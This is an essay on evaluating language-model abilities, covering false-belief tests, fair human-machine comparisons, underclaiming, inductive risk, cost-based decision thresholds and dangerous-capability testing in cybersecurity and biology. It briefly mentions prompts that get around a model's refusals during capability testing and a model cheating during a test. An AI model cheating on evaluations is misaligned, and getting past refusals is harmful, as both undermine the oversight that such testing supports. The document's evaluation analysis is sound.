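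They also doubt that token prediction is the better explanation. It is simpler because it assumes no mental states, but simplicity is a reason to prefer one explanation over another only if the two are otherwise equally good. Any output is consistent with the model predicting tokens, so we can't use that explanation to predict which questions the model will get wrong. If the model has theory of mind, however, we should expect it to succeed on other tasks that require it. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) similarly argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that people who call models mere next-token predictors should give more justification than they have.

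A sceptic can answer that developers train language models to produce the kind of text people write, so fluent conversation is much weaker evidence of a mind in a model than in a pen-pal. Grzankowski and colleagues accept a version of this argument about consciousness. The training text is full of people's descriptions of their feelings, which is plausibly the whole reason a model can write them. The sceptic may add that the training text also contains many false-belief stories with their answers.

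A model may learn to reason by practising on such stories, as they could reply, but this only shows that the ability is possible. Somebody has to test the model on different stories, as the sceptic wanted, to find out whether it learned to reason or just learned the original ones.

Their conclusion is also more modest than the pen-pal example suggests. They want to attribute beliefs and desires only in an undemanding sense, in which a belief is roughly an internal state that represents something and helps produce behaviour in the right way. They are much more cautious about consciousness, and admit that everyone who sees a mind in a language model might be mistaken.

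The starting assumption matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose a doubter starts with odds of 9 to 1 against a model having an ability, and a believer starts with 9 to 1 in favour. After a test that favours the ability by 3 to 1, the doubter should think it 25 per cent likely and the believer 96 per cent. If the test favoured it by 1,000 to 1 instead, both should be more than 99 per cent sure. When a decisive test is easy to run, as it is for multiplication, there is little point in arguing about the starting assumption. People argue about it for theory of mind because they can't agree on what would count as a decisive test.

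### Equally fair tests

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) wants researchers to assess machines as psychologists assess infants and chimpanzees. Babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, apparently because they expect the floating object to fall. So when a baby keeps dropping a favourite toy, it is apparently because the baby can't control its hands well, not because it doesn't know that things fall.

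On this view, anyone who takes a machine's failure as evidence of a deep difference between it and people has to show that both had an equal chance to succeed. Firestone describes three ways to arrange this: give machines some human limitations, give people some of the machine's limitations, or give each a version of the task that suits it. His examples come from programs that label pictures.

One such program had to choose from a fixed list of labels that didn't include "meaningless pattern", and it confidently labelled a pattern of stripes and swirls "crossword puzzle". That looks absurd, but when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of list, those people agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.

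In another experiment, people and programs tried to recognise objects from small pieces of photographs, which the researchers had chosen by testing people. People's accuracy collapsed when the pieces shrank below a certain size, while the programs' accuracy declined gradually. The researchers took this as a sign that people and programs see in fundamentally different ways. But when Christina Funke and her colleagues chose pieces by testing a program, its accuracy collapsed too.

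Fair tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers raised one, called Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Similarly, nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but did no better or hardly better than chance when asked whether two shapes were the same. People find this question trivial, and a limited choice of labels can't explain the failure, because "same" and "different" were the only possible answers. (These were networks of the 2010s, and not language models.)

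Someone who has to use a machine may not care whether the test was fair. If a hospital's program must choose from a fixed list of diagnoses, patients whose condition isn't on the list will get a wrong diagnosis, and it won't help them that a doctor limited to the same list would have done no better. Firestone's demand for a fair test is reasonable for his question, which is whether machines resemble people, but it gives a buyer no reason to excuse the failure.

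Adjusting a test to make it fairer to a model can also go too far, because each adjustment may supply part of the ability under test, as the sentence about Anna recognising what was in the container did for GPT-4. A fair test must also offset the model's advantages. A model that has read thousands of published psychology experiments has an advantage that few human volunteers share, so the test needs questions that are new to the model as well as clear instructions.

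### Comparing machines with idealised people

Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers excuse people more readily than models. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, calls a related mistake anthropofabulation, which is measuring an animal or machine against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. Psychologists once compared children sitting on a parent's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger through a sheet of plastic, and overlooked the difference in conditions because they assumed that human intelligence didn't depend on such comforts.

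Critics often say that neural networks need far more examples than people do. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned from over 160,000 human games and then about 100 million games against itself, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner thinks such comparisons undercount what people learn from. Human vision takes in at least ten images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets at least 6,000 views of it from different angles, even though this looks like one example. The brain also replays memories during sleep, so Buckner puts the infant's fair count in the tens of thousands.

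The correction is useful, though it may go too far. Six thousand views of one toy are far less varied than 6,000 photographs of different toys, and Buckner acknowledges that it is hard to decide which features of human learning should count. His argument also leaves out language. A language model is trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and that difference remains however we count a person's glimpses of objects.

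Buckner's warning about words is easier to apply to language models. When critics say that a machine lacks "real" learning or "genuine" intelligence, he suggests asking whether the adjective has a fixed meaning. If it doesn't, they can raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. One group of critics counted learning as real only if the learner could prove from formal definitions what it had learned, as in a mathematical proof. By that standard, children don't really learn to walk. A model's defenders can also shift the standard, since Buckner notes that people can define "competence" in different ways too.

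The simplest protection is to test people on the same questions, as Trott and colleagues did with their false-belief stories. Human scores matter less when someone wants to rely on the model. For example, many people make mistakes in long multiplication, but a calculator has to be more reliable than they are to be useful.

### When researchers claim too little

A cautious researcher might think it safest to say that models can't do things. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that this is a mistake with its own costs. (The paper predates ChatGPT, so its examples are old, but the habits it describes are not.)

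His first example is a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added misleading sentences to a reading test. The best program they studied dropped from 81 points on the ordinary test to 39 on the harder of their two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 on the ordinary test and 69 on that harder version, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems.

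Part of the trouble is that careful analysis takes time. Bowman looked at ten analyses of language models presented at a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT, which dates from 2018. Someone reading these papers would have compared new models' successes with old models' failures. On one set of common-sense questions, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa got 96 per cent right.

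Bowman asks anyone who reports a failure to state three things:

1. what kind of model failed;
2. whether it is much less capable than the best current models;
3. whether the tester designed the test to trick that model or one like it.

He doesn't ask for the same when a model succeeds, because developers usually try to keep successes and fix failures in the next model. An old failure is therefore more likely to be out of date than an old success.

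Understating what models can do also makes researchers less persuasive. If a company's managers can see that a system does its job well, they will stop listening to researchers who say that it understands nothing. They may then ignore the same researchers' accurate warnings that it treats some groups unfairly. Governments that believe models are weak won't prepare for what the next models can do.

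A critic could reply that developers profit when people overestimate their products, while few companies profit from papers about failures, so a little excess pessimism among researchers might bring the public closer to the truth. Bowman grants that hype is probably worst in company publicity and the press, and that it does harm. But exaggerating models' failures is a poor remedy, because readers can't tell how much to correct for. A company manager and a worried official would also want to correct in opposite directions.

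The consequences he describes are reasons to check a negative claim as carefully as a positive one. But they aren't evidence about any model, so they can't show that the negative claim is false.

### How costly is a mistake?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that how strong the evidence for a scientific hypothesis must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. We would demand very good evidence, for example, that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis inductive risk.

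Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. This is attractive for tests of language models because many people use the same result for different purposes. A tester can report that a model succeeded in 80 of 100 attempts without knowing how serious a mistake would be for each reader.

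Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who states a probability must accept that the evidence supports that figure, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. An official can rarely use a spreadsheet of test results, so someone has to reduce it to a few categories. Whoever decides where "dangerous" begins also decides which mistakes to risk.

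Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, goes further. She uses studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, to argue that the consequences of errors should influence choices made during the research, well before anyone gives advice. People who test language models also face such choices when they decide how to mark a borderline answer, when to stop looking for better prompts, and what to do with an attempt in which the model cheated.

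The final number can hide the cautious choices behind it. If a tester marks every doubtful answer as harmful and an official then adds a safety margin, the same concern counts against the model twice, and readers of the report can't tell. Testers can avoid this by publishing the result under each reasonable choice, as METR did when it calculated three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can then decide for themselves how much each kind of error matters. This doesn't work for the choice of when to stop looking for prompts, because the tester can't report what further searching would have found.

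### Deriving a threshold

The argument becomes more precise with a little arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that a model has an ability. We can make two mistakes. A false alarm means acting as if the ability is present when it isn't, and costs *F*. A miss means acting as if it is absent when it is present, and costs *M*. Suppose that being right costs nothing. Then the average costs are

acting as if it is present: (1 − *p*) × *F*

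acting as if it is absent: *p* × *M*.

The first is smaller when (1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, which we can rearrange as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose that wrongly assuming a model has an ability does harm A, and wrongly assuming it lacks the ability does harm B. We should act as if the model has the ability when the probability that it does is greater than A / (A + B).

| Relative costs | Act as if the ability is present above |
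|---|---|
| A miss is 99 times worse | 1 per cent |
| A miss is 9 times worse | 10 per cent |
| The mistakes are equally bad | 50 per cent |
| A false alarm is 9 times worse | 90 per cent |
| A false alarm is 99 times worse | 99 per cent |

For a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, failing to detect it is usually much worse than wrongly concluding that the model has it. If it is 99 times worse, a 1 per cent probability that the model has the ability is enough to justify precautions. When someone wants to rely on a model, wrongly concluding that it has an ability means trusting it to do something it can't do. If that is nine times worse than wrongly declining to rely on it, they should be at least 90 per cent sure that the model has the ability before relying on it.

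Suppose we think it 20 per cent likely that a model can find and exploit security holes without help. An official who takes precautions at a likelihood of 1 per cent or more should take them here. A company that would replace its security testers with the model only at 90 per cent or more should keep its testers. The official and the company agree about the evidence, so neither needs to persuade the other.

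They would also need very different evidence to change their minds. A probability of 20 per cent means odds of 4 to 1 against the ability. To reach 90 per cent, or 9 to 1 in favour, the company needs evidence that is 36 times as likely if the model has the ability as if it doesn't. To drop to 1 per cent, or 99 to 1 against, the official needs evidence that is about 25 times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it. The burden of proof has moved, because anyone who wants the company to use the model must show that it has the ability, while anyone who wants the official to drop the precautions must show that it doesn't.

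In practice, the company and the official would probably also start from different probabilities. The company needs the model to work reliably with its own software and staff. The official has to worry about what the most skilful attacker could get from the model after many attempts. That is a claim about possibility, which is much easier for a model to satisfy than a claim about reliability.

The formula requires figures for the losses, which people often can't give. It also covers only two actions, whereas a developer can test for longer or release a model to a few customers first. With *F* = 1, *M* = 99 and a probability of 5 per cent, the average loss is 0.95 with precautions and 4.95 without them. A test that always gave the right answer would prevent both mistakes, so it would be worth up to 0.95. As Bowman points out, the operator of a harmful system is often not the person it harms.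 An operator that counts only its own losses will choose a different threshold from the public's.

### Looking for a dangerous ability

One success can be enough to establish that a model has a dangerous ability, as with any claim that something is possible. A failed search for the ability is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Prompts that get around a model's refusals count as evidence of ability because they show what it can do when it doesn't refuse.

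How much a failed search proves depends on how good the search was. Suppose the ability is 20 per cent likely, and the testers would bring it out half the time if it were there. When they find nothing, the probability drops only to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11 per cent.

If testers would find the ability nine times in ten when it exists, failing to find it lowers the probability that the model has it to about 2.4 per cent. To get that probability below 1 per cent, they would have to find the ability about 96 per cent of the time when it exists. Testers seldom know how often they would find it. For very rare harms, Kaur's arithmetic suggests that more prompts alone won't provide strong enough evidence either.

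In April 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported that a model had for the first time completed the institute's simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This is poor reliability, and the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent. But the result refutes the claim that the model can't complete the attack. If the true rate is 30 per cent and the attempts are independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

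Ten failures would have been much less informative, because a model that completes the attack once in 20 attempts on average will fail ten times in a row about 60 per cent of the time.

The evidence about biological weapons is harder to interpret. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether language models from mid-2025 helped novices with biology lab work. The trial found no significant benefit on its main measure, but the interval around that result was wide, so the models may still have helped.

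A hypothetical trial shows why the width of the confidence interval matters. If 100 novices work with a model and 100 without, and 6 in each group finish the task, the observed benefit is zero, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference extends about 7 percentage points either way. The model might have doubled the success rate from 6 to 12 per cent, or it might have lowered it. The trial would be good evidence against a rise from 6 to 20 per cent but almost no evidence against a doubling.

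Whether that is reassuring depends on the threshold. Someone deciding whether to pay for a model as a laboratory assistant could reasonably decline after this result, because nobody has shown that the model helps, but an official worried about weapons can't conclude that it doesn't. We also learn little from the trial about the models of late 2026, or about people who already have some training.

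### "We cannot rule it out"

Developers now sometimes take precautions before they have shown that a model has a dangerous ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has a level called High and a more serious one called Critical. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first launch that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The company described this as precautionary.

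On 7 August, Reuters reported, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra wherever that work didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level, and two days later it began to release it. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities.

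These decisions follow the reasoning behind the low threshold. The February rating required evidence of safety, so uncertainty led to more protection.

One objection is that nobody could prove such a statement wrong. There is always another prompt to try, so a developer could say indefinitely that it can't rule out an ability. The phrase "can't rule out" is literally true even of UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks its tokens at random. Developers could also use the statement as advertising, since a model that might be dangerous sounds powerful. False alarms can also do harm, for example when people who defend computer networks lose access to a useful tool.

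The objection is right that "we cannot rule it out" is not a checkable claim on its own. The phrase describes the state of the evidence, and the developer must add what would rule it out before anyone can check the claim. OpenAI could say, for instance, that it puts the probability above 1 per cent and would lower its estimate if skilled testers with a stated budget failed on a stated set of networks. Outsiders could then argue about the estimate, the budget or the networks. Without such a condition, a developer can keep a precaution indefinitely or drop it when it becomes inconvenient, and outsiders can't tell whether the evidence has changed.

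Another objection is that a success in a simulation may not carry over to real conditions. A real network may have staff watching for intruders, who may close the way in after an attacker's first failure. The estimate of a 97 per cent chance of success in ten attempts would then be far too high. In biology, a model might give correct written advice that a novice can't carry out in the lab.

This is a good reason not to read the institute's 3 in 10 as a forecast of how often real attacks will succeed, but a weaker reason to do nothing. Suppose only one simulated success in 20 reflects an ability that would work on real networks. The probability of real danger is then 5 per cent, well above a threshold of 1 per cent. Somebody who thinks precautions are more expensive, and that a miss is only nine times worse than a false alarm, would have a threshold of 10 per cent and could wait for a more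 realistic test.
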